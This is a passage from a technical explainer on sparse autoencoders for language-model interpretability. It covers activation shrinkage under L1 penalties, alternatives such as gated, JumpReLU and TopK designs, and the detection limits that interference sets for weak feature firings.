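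Short reconstructions do not by themselves show shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect SAE produces them even when it has no bias towards small activations. For such an SAE, the average squared norm of the reconstruction equals that of the input minus the average squared error. If it captures 80% of the input's squared norm, its norm ratio is about √0.8, or 0.89, without any shrinkage. Conversely, the last layer's reconstructions were already the right length, yet its error fell by as much as in any other layer.

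Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore measured the multiplier that would minimise the error of the whole reconstruction. An unbiased SAE needs a multiplier of 1, even if its reconstructions are inaccurate. L1 SAEs trained on a one-layer language model needed multipliers above 1, which grew with the penalty weight. The team also found shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-2.8B. These results support Wright and Sharkey's conclusion better than the norm ratios do, although a single multiplier for a whole SAE doesn't measure how much each firing lost.

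More than 90% of the squared error remained after Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning. One reason could be that a multiplier cannot undo a subtraction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested a more flexible repair by freezing an L1 SAE and learning a multiplier and a shift for each latent, applied only where the latent was already active. With only one feature, this would exactly restore every activation that survived the penalty. It removed the overall shrinkage, but reconstruction improved only a little and remained much worse than in an SAE with a separate gate for deciding which latents fire. They conclude that L1 training also leaves the encoder and decoder with worse directions, which correcting magnitudes cannot fix.

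Wright and Sharkey also tried fine-tuning the encoder, including one version that tuned only its bias. Every version that changed the encoder made far more latents active, because the loss no longer penalized activation. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) later adopted the safer method of training the decoder and a multiplier with the encoder frozen.

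### Strength and firing rate in the trained SAEs

The formula also predicts that a feature of strength g needs a corrective multiplier of g/(g − 0.512), which is large for weak features and approaches 1 for strong ones. The multiplier should not depend on how often the feature fires. Wright and Sharkey checked this in layer 5, leaving out latents that almost never fired, and report similar results elsewhere.

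As predicted, the multiplier tended to be smaller for latents with stronger average activations (its correlation with the logarithm of average activation strength was −0.710). Contrary to the prediction about firing rate, latents that fired more frequently tended to need larger corrections (the correlation with the logarithm of firing rate was 0.786).

Strength and firing rate might be hard to separate if latents that fire often also fire weakly. A partial correlation measures the relationship with one variable after removing what the other accounts for linearly. The partial correlation was −0.501 for strength and 0.652 for firing rate, so each mattered separately and firing rate mattered more. The four correlations imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log firing rate. SynthSAEBench has the reverse pattern, although the activations of L1-trained latents need not match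 the features in the model.

A second check used the amount added to each latent's average activation, which the formula predicts to be the same for all latents. Contrary to that prediction, stronger latents gained more when firing rate was held constant, with a partial correlation of 0.378 between the gain and log strength. The raw correlation was close to zero, at −0.078, because stronger latents tended to fire less often, which masked the effect. Firing rate again had the larger partial correlation, at 0.646.

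Both checks compare the average strengths of different latents, so neither tests whether a feature's weak and strong firings lose the same amount. Fine-tuning with one multiplier per latent cannot test this, because it always adds more to strong firings than to weak ones. Synthetic data with known strengths could be used to test it instead.

### Regression dilution

Wright and Sharkey describe a second way activations can come out too small, called regression dilution, which doesn't require a sparsity penalty. When the input to a regression is noisier, a high reading is weaker evidence of a high true value, so the best slope is closer to zero. In an SAE, the noise is interference that reaches the encoder from other features.

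Dilution pulls strengths towards their mean, whereas an L1 penalty lowers all of them. Suppose feature C's strength has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 when it fires, and the encoder's reading of it contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best linear estimate then uses a slope of 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. On average, it estimates firings at 3 as 2.8 and firings at 1 as 1.2. A wider spread of strengths makes dilution milder, because noise then accounts for less of the variation in the readings.

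Wright and Sharkey suggest that rare features are diluted more, because accidental interference accounts for a larger share of their latents' activations. A calculation over all inputs, including those where the feature is absent, shows why this might happen. For a feature that has magnitude 2 whenever it fires, with the same noise level on every input, the best slope is 0.79 at a firing rate of 40% and 0.38 at 4%. A real latent should be diluted less than this, because its ReLU removes much of the noise on inputs where the feature is absent.

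Dilution does not explain the correlation with firing rate, because it should weaken rare features most, while the largest corrections went to frequent latents. Wright and Sharkey also regard dilution as a fault of the encoder that their fine-tuning could not repair, so they still expected the multipliers to be unrelated to firing rate. They did not measure dilution separately.

The decoder's bias is another possible explanation. In the one-feature case, a trainable bias can supply part of the feature's strength without being penalized, though it adds a small error whenever the feature is absent. The activation then falls short by cd/(2(1 − p)) instead of cd/2, so the shortfall is larger for frequent features. The direction is right, but the effect seems too small for most latents. Even in the layer with the most active latents, the average firing rate was about 4%, which raises the predicted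 shortfall only from 0.512 to 0.533.

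## Penalties and activation functions that reduce shrinkage

The weight of an L1 penalty sets both the weakest firing that a latent responds to and how much every stronger firing shrinks. Raising the weight to keep out interference therefore increases shrinkage. Several designs published in 2024 loosen or break this link. Some change the shape of the penalty so that it shrinks strong firings less, and others change the encoder so that the penalty no longer acts on firing strengths.

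### Three penalties with the same cut-off

Take the one-feature case again. The feature fires at strength g, its latent responds with activation a, and the loss, this time without Wright and Sharkey's division by d, is

loss = (g − a)² + λ S(a)

Different choices of S give different rules for turning g into a. To compare the rules below fairly, we choose λ separately for each so that the latent starts to respond at g = 1.

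With the L1 penalty, S(a) = a and the best activation is g − λ/2, which is the soft thresholding of the lasso. A cut-off of 1 therefore requires λ = 2.

An L0 penalty adds the same amount, λ, to the loss for any activation above zero. Because the penalty doesn't grow with the activation, the best nonzero value is a = g, which gives a total loss of λ. An activation of zero gives a loss of g². The optimal rule is therefore hard thresholding, which sets a = g when g² is greater than λ and a = 0 when it is smaller. A cut-off of 1 requires λ = 1.

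The square-root penalty, S(a) = √a, lies between the two. The slope of the loss is zero where

g − a = λ/(4√a)

The shortfall on the left gets smaller as the activation grows. This equation gives the best non-zero activation, but zero could give a lower loss, so the latent should fire only if the loss at that activation is below g², the loss at zero. The two losses are equal when a = 2g/3. For a cut-off of g = 1, a is then 2/3 and the equation gives λ ≈ 1.09. The latent's output therefore jumps from 0 to about 0.67 at the cut-off.

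| Penalty | λ | Output for 1.5 | Output for 3 | Output for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Square root | 1.09 | 1.26 | 2.84 | 9.91 |
| L0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |

The L1 penalty shrinks the three strengths, from weakest to strongest, by 67%, 33% and 10%, while the square-root penalty shrinks them by 16%, 5% and 1%. Both penalties make the feature's strength appear to vary more than it does. The strongest firing is 6.7 times the weakest in the data, but 7.9 times under the square-root penalty and 18 times under L1.

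### Why concave penalties are harder to train

The square root is a concave penalty, so each further increase in activation adds less to the penalty than the one before. It therefore shrinks strong activations only slightly, but its concavity can also cause training to get stuck in a poor solution.

Under L1, the one-feature loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent moves towards it from any starting point. The square-root penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so zero is always a local minimum, however strong the feature. With g = 1.5 and the λ in the table, the loss has a local minimum at 0, a lower one at 1.26, and a local maximum between them at about 0.034. An activation that starts below this maximum moves to zero and stays there. With g = 10 the maximum is at about 0.0007, so weak firings get stuck at zero more easily than strong ones. A latent uses the same encoder for all its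 inputs, so updates from its strong firings may also raise its weak activations above the maximum, but not if its activations start low on every input.

The L0 penalty is flat everywhere except for the jump at zero, so its gradient gives no information about which latents to switch off.

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) reports that early runs with strongly concave penalties got stuck in local optima. There is less evidence on approximate L0 penalties. In the LessWrong post *experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity*, half or more of the latents died when such a penalty was used alone, and squared error was several times higher. An L1 penalty alone gave similarly poor results in the same set-up. Both needed a further penalty on how often latents fire, and with it the L1 version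 used about twice as many active latents as the L0 version for a similar error.

### Square-root, tanh and p-annealing penalties

To compare more designs, suppose a feature fires at strengths 0.5, 1 and 10, each equally often. Its coefficient of variation is 1.14, slightly above that of an exponential distribution. The table below uses a cut-off of 0.8, just below the firing at strength 1.

| Penalty on activation a | λ | Output for 0.5 | Output for 1 | Output for 10 |
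|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (L1) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 9.20 |
| tanh(a) | 1.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 10.00 |
| √a | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 9.94 |
| a^0.2 (end of p-annealing) | 0.68 | 0 | 0.93 | 9.99 |
| 1 if a > 0 (L0) | 0.64 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The tanh penalty, which Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues proposed in early 2024, rises almost in proportion to a when a is small and levels off at 1. It therefore penalizes the firing at 1 nearly as much as L1 does, but barely shrinks the firing at 10. How much it shrinks a firing depends on the units of the activations. Typical firings in SynthSAEBench have strengths between 4 and 5, where the slope of tanh is less than 0.2% of the slope of L1. At that scale, the penalty would hardly shrink a firing, but it would also do little to switch off unnecessary latents.

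In *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained SAEs with the square-root penalty on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They also deleted the weakest latent activations because they found that these, unlike strong activations, were typically not interpretable. The two changes together gave lower squared error with fewer active latents. Only the square-root penalty addresses shrinkage. Deleting weak activations raises the detection threshold, and it is unclear whether this removes noise or real weak firings, as with the weak activations of the Arabic latent.

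Karvonen and colleagues' p-annealing uses the penalty λ Σ aᵖ and lowers p during training. It starts at p = 1, the L1 penalty, so that training first settles near a good solution to this easier problem. After 10,000 steps, p falls linearly, reaching 0.2 at the end. Under the one-feature rule, when an input just passes the cut-off, the latent's output as a share of the input is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p). This share rises from 0 at p = 1 to 0.67 at p = 0.5 and 0.89 at p = 0.2, so soft thresholding gradually turns almost into hard thresholding.

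Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty. An activation of 0.1 contributes 0.1 at p = 1 and 0.63 at p = 0.2, while an activation of 10 contributes 10 at first and 1.58 at the end. Karvonen and colleagues therefore rescale λ every time p changes, using recent batches of activations:

new λ = old λ × (Σ aᵖ with the old p) / (Σ aᵖ with the new p)

Keeping λ fixed instead made the penalty far too weak early in training, and the results were worse than with a constant p throughout.

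A 2024 study tested p-annealing on two eight-layer models, one trained on human chess games and the other on random legal games of Othello. Board games have known properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3", so there is no need to build synthetic activations. The coverage score is the best F1 score that any latent achieves as a detector of a given property, averaged over all properties. SAEs trained with p-annealing scored consistently higher than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about as high as gated SAEs, which need more computation.

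More accurate activation strengths probably explain little of this improvement. Karvonen and colleagues count a latent as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and they try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. Shrinkage leaves the surviving activations in the same order, so choosing the best cut-off should compensate for most of its effect on F1. The higher coverage suggests that the latents fire on better-chosen inputs. The best coverage of chess pieces on squares was still only 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes, which researchers train on labelled examples.

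Both p-annealing and gated SAEs improved on the L1 baseline by similar amounts in the ratio γ, a direct measure of shrinkage that is explained below and equals 1 when there is no overall shrinkage. Karvonen and colleagues give values of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello, without separating the training methods, and suggest that the models or their data may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that their formula for the baseline loss contains the length of the reconstruction error, where most papers have its square. Under that loss, an activation falls short by λ times the length of the entire error, so layers that are harder to reconstruct will also show more shrinkage.

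### Gated SAEs

With the concave penalties, a single activation determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compute these separately, using two paths in the encoder. The gate path computes a score for each latent and outputs one if the score is above zero and zero otherwise. The magnitude path computes the latent's strength with a ReLU, and the SAE multiplies the two outputs. Both paths use the same encoder direction for each latent but have their own scale and bias, so the architecture adds only two parameters per latent to a standard SAE.

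The sparsity penalty should then apply to the gate alone. A step function has a gradient of zero, though, so reconstruction error cannot teach the gate when to open. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this with a loss of three terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gate scores) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The first term trains the final reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate's positive scores, which by itself would close every gate. The last term prevents this by requiring the gate scores, passed through a frozen copy of the decoder, to reconstruct the input as well. In tests on a one-layer language model, performance fell when the last term could also change the decoder. Giving the two paths separate encoder directions made results slightly worse.

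In the one-feature case, the gate has the same loss as an ordinary L1 latent, so its best score is g − λ/2 and it opens when g exceeds λ/2. The magnitude path has no penalty and returns g. The gated SAE therefore zeroes the same firings as an L1 SAE but keeps the rest at full strength, as an L0 rule does. With λ = 1.6, firings at 0.5, 1 and 10 become 0, 1 and 10.

A toy example from the same paper shows why a ReLU has difficulty both detecting a feature and measuring its magnitude. Suppose that readings along a feature's direction have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the feature is absent, because of interference, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU latent with its threshold at 0 measures the feature accurately but fires on half the inputs where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to 16%, but the latent then subtracts 1 from every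 reading above the threshold, so a reading of 2 gives 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the spread, because readings of 1.5 and 2.5 become 1 and 3. The coefficient of variation rises from 0.25 to about 0.5. A gated latent can use a threshold of 1 and still measure from 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues present the example as an untested aid to intuition, with numbers chosen for clarity.

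On real models, gated SAEs needed roughly half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for similar reconstruction. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 recovered 97.14% of the loss, meaning that its reconstructions avoided that share of the extra prediction loss caused by replacing the activations with zeros. An L1 SAE needed an L0 of 27.8 to reach 97.15%, although it had 50% more latents. The difference in interpretability was smaller and less certain. Blinded human raters scored gated latents 0.13 higher on average on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

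Their frozen-encoder repair had shown that correcting L1 activations explains only a small part of the gated SAEs' advantage. They also compared the dictionaries directly, by discarding the trained encoders and using a search algorithm to choose latents for each input. Gated dictionaries were better at most sparsity levels, but the best L1 dictionary, from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, came close to the best gated one, trained with about 20. A strong L1 penalty seems to harm the learned directions more than a weak one does, and a good part of the remaining gap comes from the encoders.

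### JumpReLU and TopK

Because the two paths of a gated encoder share a direction, the whole encoder is mathematically the same as a single layer followed by a JumpReLU with a threshold for each latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this simpler form directly. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a paper that compares SAE latents with neurons, gives the usual loss:

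L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The last factor is the number of active latents. Neither the threshold nor this count has a useful gradient, so training uses straight-through estimators. These keep the exact step function when computing the output and substitute a non-zero slope when computing the gradient. In the one-feature case, the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.64 it is 0.8, and the outputs for 0.5, 1 and 10 are 0, 1 and 10.

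The penalty matters as much as the activation function. The best activation for a JumpReLU latent trained under an L1 penalty is still g − λ/2, so the firing at 1 still comes out as 0.2. Glen Taggart's ProLU, which appeared at about the same time as gated SAEs, made a similar change to the activation function, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that it did not solve the problems of L1.

A TopK SAE has no size penalty, so the latents it keeps can take the strengths that reconstruct the input best. It will almost always keep the firing at 10, which will come out near 10. The firings at 1 and 0.5 also come out near their true strengths if they are kept, but whether they are kept depends on how many other latents have higher scores on the same input. If nothing else in the data is active, even the firing at 0.5 is kept, so TopK has no fixed cut-off to compare with the others.

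Which design performs best in published comparisons depends partly on who ran them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which introduced TopK to this field, found it better overall than L1, ProLU and gated SAEs, though its squared error on GPT-2 was close to that of gated SAEs. In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed Gemma 2 9B activations better than gated or TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. These comparisons measure total error, so they do not isolate the effect of shrinkage.

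Another way to reduce shrinkage requires no new training method. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that it was sometimes more efficient to train with a weak L1 penalty and apply a threshold or TopK rule afterwards than to train with a strong penalty. The one-feature case suggests why. A penalty of λ = 0.4 subtracts only 0.2, so the three firings become 0.3, 0.8 and 9.8. Deleting activations below 0.6 then gives 0, 0.8 and 9.8. This removes firings that were originally below 0.8. A penalty strong enough to do the same without a threshold would subtract 0.8 from every firing, giving 0, 0.2 and 9.2.

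Hard thresholds can turn a small amount of interference into a large change in a latent's activation. When interference moves a reading from 0.79 to 0.81, a latent with a threshold of 0.8 jumps from 0 to 0.81, while an L1 latent with the same cut-off moves only from 0 to 0.01. Attribution methods that estimate a latent's effect by adding up gradients between two inputs also miss the jump, because it is not reflected in the gradients on either side of the threshold.

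### Measuring the remaining shrinkage

To test whether gated SAEs solve shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues again used the multiplier m that best scales an SAE's reconstructions to match its inputs. Their bias measure is its reciprocal:

γ = 1/m = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

A value below 1 means the reconstructions are too small overall. The table shows pairs of SAEs with similar L0 from their results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B. Each block of the model consists of an attention layer and an MLP layer, and adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream.

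| Activations | L1 SAE: L0 | L1 SAE: γ | Gated SAE: L0 | Gated SAE: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 10.4 | 0.773 | 10.0 | 1.003 |
| Attention output | 10.8 | 0.715 | 10.1 | 0.997 |
| Attention output | 50.3 | 0.841 | 55.2 | 0.994 |
| MLP output | 26.0 | 0.865 | 24.4 | 1.004 |
| MLP output | 43.2 | 0.874 | 46.6 | 1.002 |

The L1 reconstructions would need to be 14% to 40% larger, while the gated ones need almost no correction. A few runs gave very different values. One L1 SAE on the layer 20 residual stream had a γ of 2.18, with only 9% of its latents alive, and one gated SAE at layer 6 had a γ of 2.56. When training goes wrong, reconstructions can evidently be too large as well as too small.

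The equations for γ in the first version of the paper were wrong because they relied on a false assumption, that the best multiplier for matching reconstructions to inputs is the reciprocal of the best multiplier for matching inputs to reconstructions. For example, if two vectors have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, the best multiplier is 0.5 in both directions, because shortening either vector brings it closer to the other. Sam Marks pointed out the mistake, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the equations and redrew their plots. The two versions agree when γ is 1, and the conclusion that gated SAEs remove overall shrinkage did not change.

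The refitting test, which re-estimates only the strengths of the active latents, is more direct. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, refitting changed TopK activations less than L1 activations, and the TopK changes were not consistently increases or decreases. It improved both types' reconstructions and the language model's predictions from them. Refitting closed only part of the gap between L1 and TopK, which is consistent with the evidence from gated SAEs that shrinkage is one of several problems with L1 training.

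In Bal's audit of July 2026, refitting raised L1 activations by nearly a quarter and left the TopK average unchanged. The audit differs from the GPT-2 result in how much refitting helped the L1 SAE. Before refitting, the average losses at about four active latents were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the reported reductions of 91% and 65% gives roughly 0.0013 and 0.0037, which would put L1 ahead. This calculation is rough because the losses are averages over three training runs and the reductions come from a single test batch. Still, it suggests that the L1 SAE activated a good set of latents for reconstruction, but at the wrong strengths.

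In the same comparison, the L1 SAEs reconstructed well but had decoder columns closely matching the directions of 77% of the 22 features that the toy network represented. The TopK SAEs had a close match for all 22.

### Firings that remain at zero

Refitting can only change latents that are already active, so it cannot recover missed firings. For the feature with strengths 0.5, 1 and 10, it changes the L1 outputs from 0, 0.2 and 9.2 to 0, 1 and 10, the same outputs as an L0 penalty with the same cut-off. One of the three firings is still missing, but the squared error falls by 84% and the surviving activations rise by 17% on average, similar to Bal's figures.

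The bias measure, γ, doesn't reflect the missing firing either. For this feature, γ is 0.92 under L1 and exactly 1 after refitting. The missing firing is a third of all firings but only 0.25% of the summed squared strength, so it adds little even to total error. A γ of 1 is good evidence that the strengths of the detected firings are right on average, weighted heavily towards the strongest ones, but it is no evidence that an SAE detects weak firings.

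A latent can even miss every firing of the feature it seems to match. Bal presented each of the 22 features by itself to a TopK SAE in which every feature had a closely matching decoder column. For two features, the matched latent never fired in 500 trials, although the absolute cosine similarities were above 0.999. The toy network had stored these features in directions opposite to other features. Since the match ignored signs, one latent counted as a match for both members of a pair, but it could fire for only one of them. A test that adjusts only active latents would miss this failure too, although weak firings and penalties don't cause it.

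Removing shrinkage could still help with weak firings indirectly. If a gated SAE needs half as many active latents for the same reconstruction, a researcher could lower the penalty and use the spare latents for weaker signals. The real saving may be smaller, because L1 SAEs tend to have many latents with very low activations, which add to L0 but do little for reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting these activations after training might close some of the gap between L1 and gated SAEs with little effort.

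Any of these SAEs would need a threshold below 0.5 to detect the firing at 0.5. Under the L0 penalty, λ would have to fall from 0.64 to below 0.25, and under L1 from 1.6 to below 1. The latent would then also respond to any interference above the new threshold.

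## The weakest firing that can be detected

Interference can make a latent fire when its feature is absent, and lowering the SAE's threshold makes these false alarms more common. The weakest firing an SAE can detect therefore depends on how large the interference is and how rare the feature is. Without interference, an SAE could detect a feature at any strength by setting its threshold just above zero.

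### One strength against Gaussian interference

Suppose a feature fires at strength g on a share p of inputs. The encoder reads g plus interference when the feature is present, and interference alone when it is absent. If the interference is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, a latent with threshold t makes an error on this share of inputs:

error = (1 − p) Q(t/s) + p Q((g − t)/s)

Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds u. The first term counts false alarms and the second counts missed firings. Raising t slightly lowers the first at a rate proportional to (1 − p) exp(−t²/2s²) and raises the second at a rate proportional to p exp(−(t − g)²/2s²). The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, and taking logarithms gives

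t = g/2 + (s²/g) ln((1 − p)/p)

For a feature that fires on half of all inputs, the best threshold is halfway between 0 and g. A rarer feature needs a higher threshold because more inputs could produce a false alarm. The table shows two features with s = 1, each firing on 1% of inputs, or 100 times in 10,000.

| Strength | Best threshold | Missed firings | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
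| 5 | 3.42 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 3.09 | 72 | 10 | 82 |

Halving the strength increases the share of missed firings from about 6% to about 72%. For the weaker feature, even the best threshold does little better than a latent that never fires, which would make 100 errors. That threshold is higher than the feature's strength, so the latent detects a firing only when interference pushes the reading up.

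The best threshold has a minimum. As g varies, the formula never gives a value below

s √(2 ln((1 − p)/p))

and it reaches this value when g equals it. With s = 1, the minimum is 2.10 for a feature that fires on 10% of inputs, 3.03 at 1%, 3.72 at 0.1% and 4.29 at 0.01%. A latent misses more than half of the firings whose strength is below its threshold, so this minimum is a reasonable definition of the detection limit. It rises slowly with rarity: a feature that fires a thousandth as often needs to be only about twice as strong.

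SAE training doesn't minimise this count of errors. In the one-feature case, the best threshold for a JumpReLU latent is √λ, whether the feature is common or rare. The count also weights misses and false alarms equally, while the effect of a false alarm on reconstruction depends on the other latents. A false alarm adds error if they already reconstruct the interfering features, but otherwise it can reduce error by reconstructing part of the interference. The formula describes how well a threshold could distinguish a present feature from an absent one, and a trained SAE may do worse.

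### Two strengths and one threshold

Now suppose a single feature still fires on 1% of inputs, but at 2.5 on half of those inputs and at 5 on the other half. Its coefficient of variation is 0.33. The threshold with the fewest errors is 3.26, between the best thresholds for features that fire at only one of these strengths (3.09 and 3.42). The next table shows the results for 10,000 inputs, which contain 50 weak firings and 50 strong ones.

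| Threshold | Weak firings missed | Strong firings missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 225 | 241 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0 | 61 | 87 |
| 3.26 | 39 | 2 | 5 | 46 |
| 4 | 47 | 8 | 0 | 55 |

At the best threshold, the latent detects 96% of the strong firings but only 22% of the weak ones. To detect 90% of the weak firings, the threshold would have to fall to 1.22, which would produce about 1,100 false alarms for 95 correct detections. Lowering a threshold to detect weak firings can therefore make a latent almost useless as a sign that its feature is present.

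Variation in strength accounts for some of these errors. A feature that always fires at 3.75, the average of the two strengths, would cause 35 errors instead of 46. But variation helps when the average is below the detection limit. With a constant strength of 2.5, the latent detects 28% of firings. If the strength is 1.25 half the time and 3.75 the other half, it detects 36% at the best threshold, nearly all of them strong, and errors fall from 82 to 70.

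A different distribution of strengths cannot lower the limit. A reading of t is exp(gt/s² − g²/2s²) times as likely when the feature fires at g as when it is absent. This ratio is at most exp(t²/2s²) for every g, and so is its average over any distribution of strengths. The threshold that gives the fewest errors must therefore be at least as high as the limit for a single strength.

### How large the interference is

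The size of s follows from the other active features. If feature j fires at strength cⱼ, it adds cⱼ (dⱼ · dᵢ) to the reading along direction dᵢ. For two random unit directions in D dimensions, the dot product has mean 0 and variance 1/D. Each firing therefore contributes a variance of cⱼ²/D, and when directions and strengths are independent these contributions add up:

s² ≈ L0 · E[c²]/D

L0 is the average number of active features, and E[c²] is their average squared strength over the inputs on which they fire. If every feature has the same mean strength and coefficient of variation (CV), E[c²] equals mean² × (1 + CV²). The detection limit, as a multiple of that mean strength, is then

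√(2 ln((1 − p)/p) × L0 × (1 + CV²)/D)

Suppose 50 features are active in 1,000 dimensions, and the feature to be detected fires on 1% of inputs. If strengths never vary, the limit is 0.68 of the mean, and the best threshold misses about 11% of firings. If strengths follow an exponential distribution with the same mean, the limit rises to 0.96 of the mean, and 62% of the feature's firings are below it. A wider spread makes more firings weak and also raises the limit, because strong firings of other features produce more interference. The variance a feature adds grows with the square of its strength, so one feature firing at 20 adds as much as sixteen firing at 5.

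The formula gives only an average. Interference is higher than it predicts for a feature that has a close neighbour, or that tends to fire together with features whose directions overlap its own. The Gaussian approximation is good when many features contribute similar amounts. When a few strong firings dominate, large readings are more common than under a Gaussian with the same variance, and a threshold set by the formula produces too many false alarms.

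### What an encoder can cancel

The formula assumes that the encoder reads along the feature's own direction, but a trained encoder can use a different direction to reduce interference. Suppose a strong feature B has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with a weak feature C. An encoder row proportional to d_C − 0.15 d_B does not respond to B. Scaling the row to read C at full strength increases the variance of the interference from unrelated features by only about 2%.

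An encoder can cancel more features in the same way, but each one uses up a dimension. If the row ignores m of the other features, whose directions are random, the remaining interference is approximately

s² ≈ (expected sum of squared strengths of the remaining features)/(D − m)

In the example with 1,000 dimensions, s² is 1.25 if the active features all fire at 5. If 100 frequently active features account for half of this, cancelling them reduces s² to about 0.69, which lowers the detection limit by about a quarter. Cancelling features that are frequent, strong or both lowers the limit most. The encoder can't cancel every feature, because in superposition there are more features than dimensions.

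O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a related limit. They assume that at most K features are active at once, with K at least 2, and that there are fewer dimensions than features but enough for an ideal method to identify the active ones. They also assume that the map from features to activations roughly preserves the lengths of sparse combinations. Under these conditions, no encoder made of one linear map followed by a fixed nonlinearity recovers every sparse combination exactly, because its scores before the nonlinearity have no more independent dimensions than its input. The proof does not give the size of the error, so it does not show how many weak firings a trained SAE would miss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover all features unless the features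 are extremely sparse, which is also when there is least interference to cancel.

### Solving for all the strengths together

A slower method can remove interference completely in some cases. Given a known dictionary and a noiseless input, it finds strengths that reproduce the input exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. Whether these are the true strengths depends on which features are active and on their signs, but not on how strongly they fire.

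Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, gives two conditions for the lasso that show why. The first uses the vector u in the span of the active directions whose dot product with each active direction is +1 or −1, matching the sign of that feature's coefficient. The dot product of u with every inactive direction must be between −1 and 1. Only the second condition depends on the strengths. It requires that the lasso not shrink any active coefficient to zero, and with no noise a small enough penalty weight always satisfies it.

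In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, a simple encoder misses C when A fires at 2 and C at 1. The strengths that reproduce this input exactly are 2 + r for A, r for B and 1 + r for C, for any number r. If negative strengths are allowed, the sum of their absolute values is smallest at r = −1, which wrongly gives A at 1, B at −1 and C at 0. The method would fail in the same way for any other positive strengths of A and C. If strengths cannot be negative, as in an SAE, the sum is smallest at r = 0, which is correct and would still be correct if C fired at 0.01.

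### The smallest coefficient when there is noise

Real activation vectors are unlikely to match a learned dictionary exactly. Features missing from the dictionary act like noise, and with noise, a feature must again exceed a minimum strength to be detected. Several theorems from 2006 to 2009 describe this minimum in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a sparse signal from few measurements. Here the measurements correspond to the D entries of an activation vector, and the unknown signal corresponds to the strengths of N features, of which k are active. All the theorems assume that the dictionary is known and define success as identifying every active feature with no false alarms.

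Wainwright's guarantee for the lasso assumes a random Gaussian dictionary and independent Gaussian noise. The directions may be correlated, but the active ones must not be too similar, and no inactive direction may be too easy to reproduce from the active ones. The guarantee holds as the numbers of dimensions, active features and inactive features all grow without limit. If all entries of the dictionary are independent, the lasso needs more than about 2k ln(N − k) + k dimensions. With fewer, it fails for any penalty weight, however strong the firings are.

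Even with enough dimensions, the weakest coefficient must be much larger than the penalty weight, which must be large enough to keep out noise. For directions of length 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, the weakest coefficient must therefore become arbitrarily large compared with σ√ln(N − k).

Even the best possible method has this minimum. *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) studied an ideal method with unlimited computing time, for a dictionary with independent Gaussian entries and Gaussian noise. Reliable recovery is impossible if the weakest squared strength is below a constant times σ² ln(N/k). This logarithm is almost the same as the one in the threshold formula, where (1 − p)/p becomes (N − k)/k if all features are equally frequent. The ideal method succeeds if the weakest squared strength is above a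 larger constant times σ² ln(N − k), there are enough dimensions for k active features, and the weakest strength grows with the size of the problem. *Sharp Sufficient Conditions on Exact Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2009) later narrowed the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions, under several assumptions about how the smallest coefficient changes with the size of the problem.

### Weak firings beside strong ones

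These limits compare the weakest firing with the noise. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, also compare it with the other firings on the same input, using the minimum-to-average ratio:

MAR = (smallest squared strength)/(average squared strength of the active features)

The ratio is 1 when all active features fire equally strongly. It can be low either because individual features vary in strength or because some features are typically weaker than others, so it does not measure magnitude spread in the sense used here. It also changes from input to input.

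Fletcher and colleagues assume independent Gaussian entries in the dictionary, Gaussian noise and a detector that knows k. As k grows without limit, even the best possible detector fails if the weakest squared strength is below about

2σ² ln(N − k) × D/(D − k + 1)

When D is much larger than k, this gives a minimum strength of σ√(2 ln(N − k)). It has the same form as the detection limit for a single feature, but the logarithm is larger because one mistake among all N features counts as failure. With 50 active features out of 10,000, the minimum is 4.3σ, compared with 3.3σ when the goal is to minimize the average number of errors.

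Their second theorem covers a very simple detector, which computes the dot product of the input with every direction and keeps the k largest in absolute value. It assumes that no more than about half of the features are active. This detector succeeds if the weakest squared strength is above about

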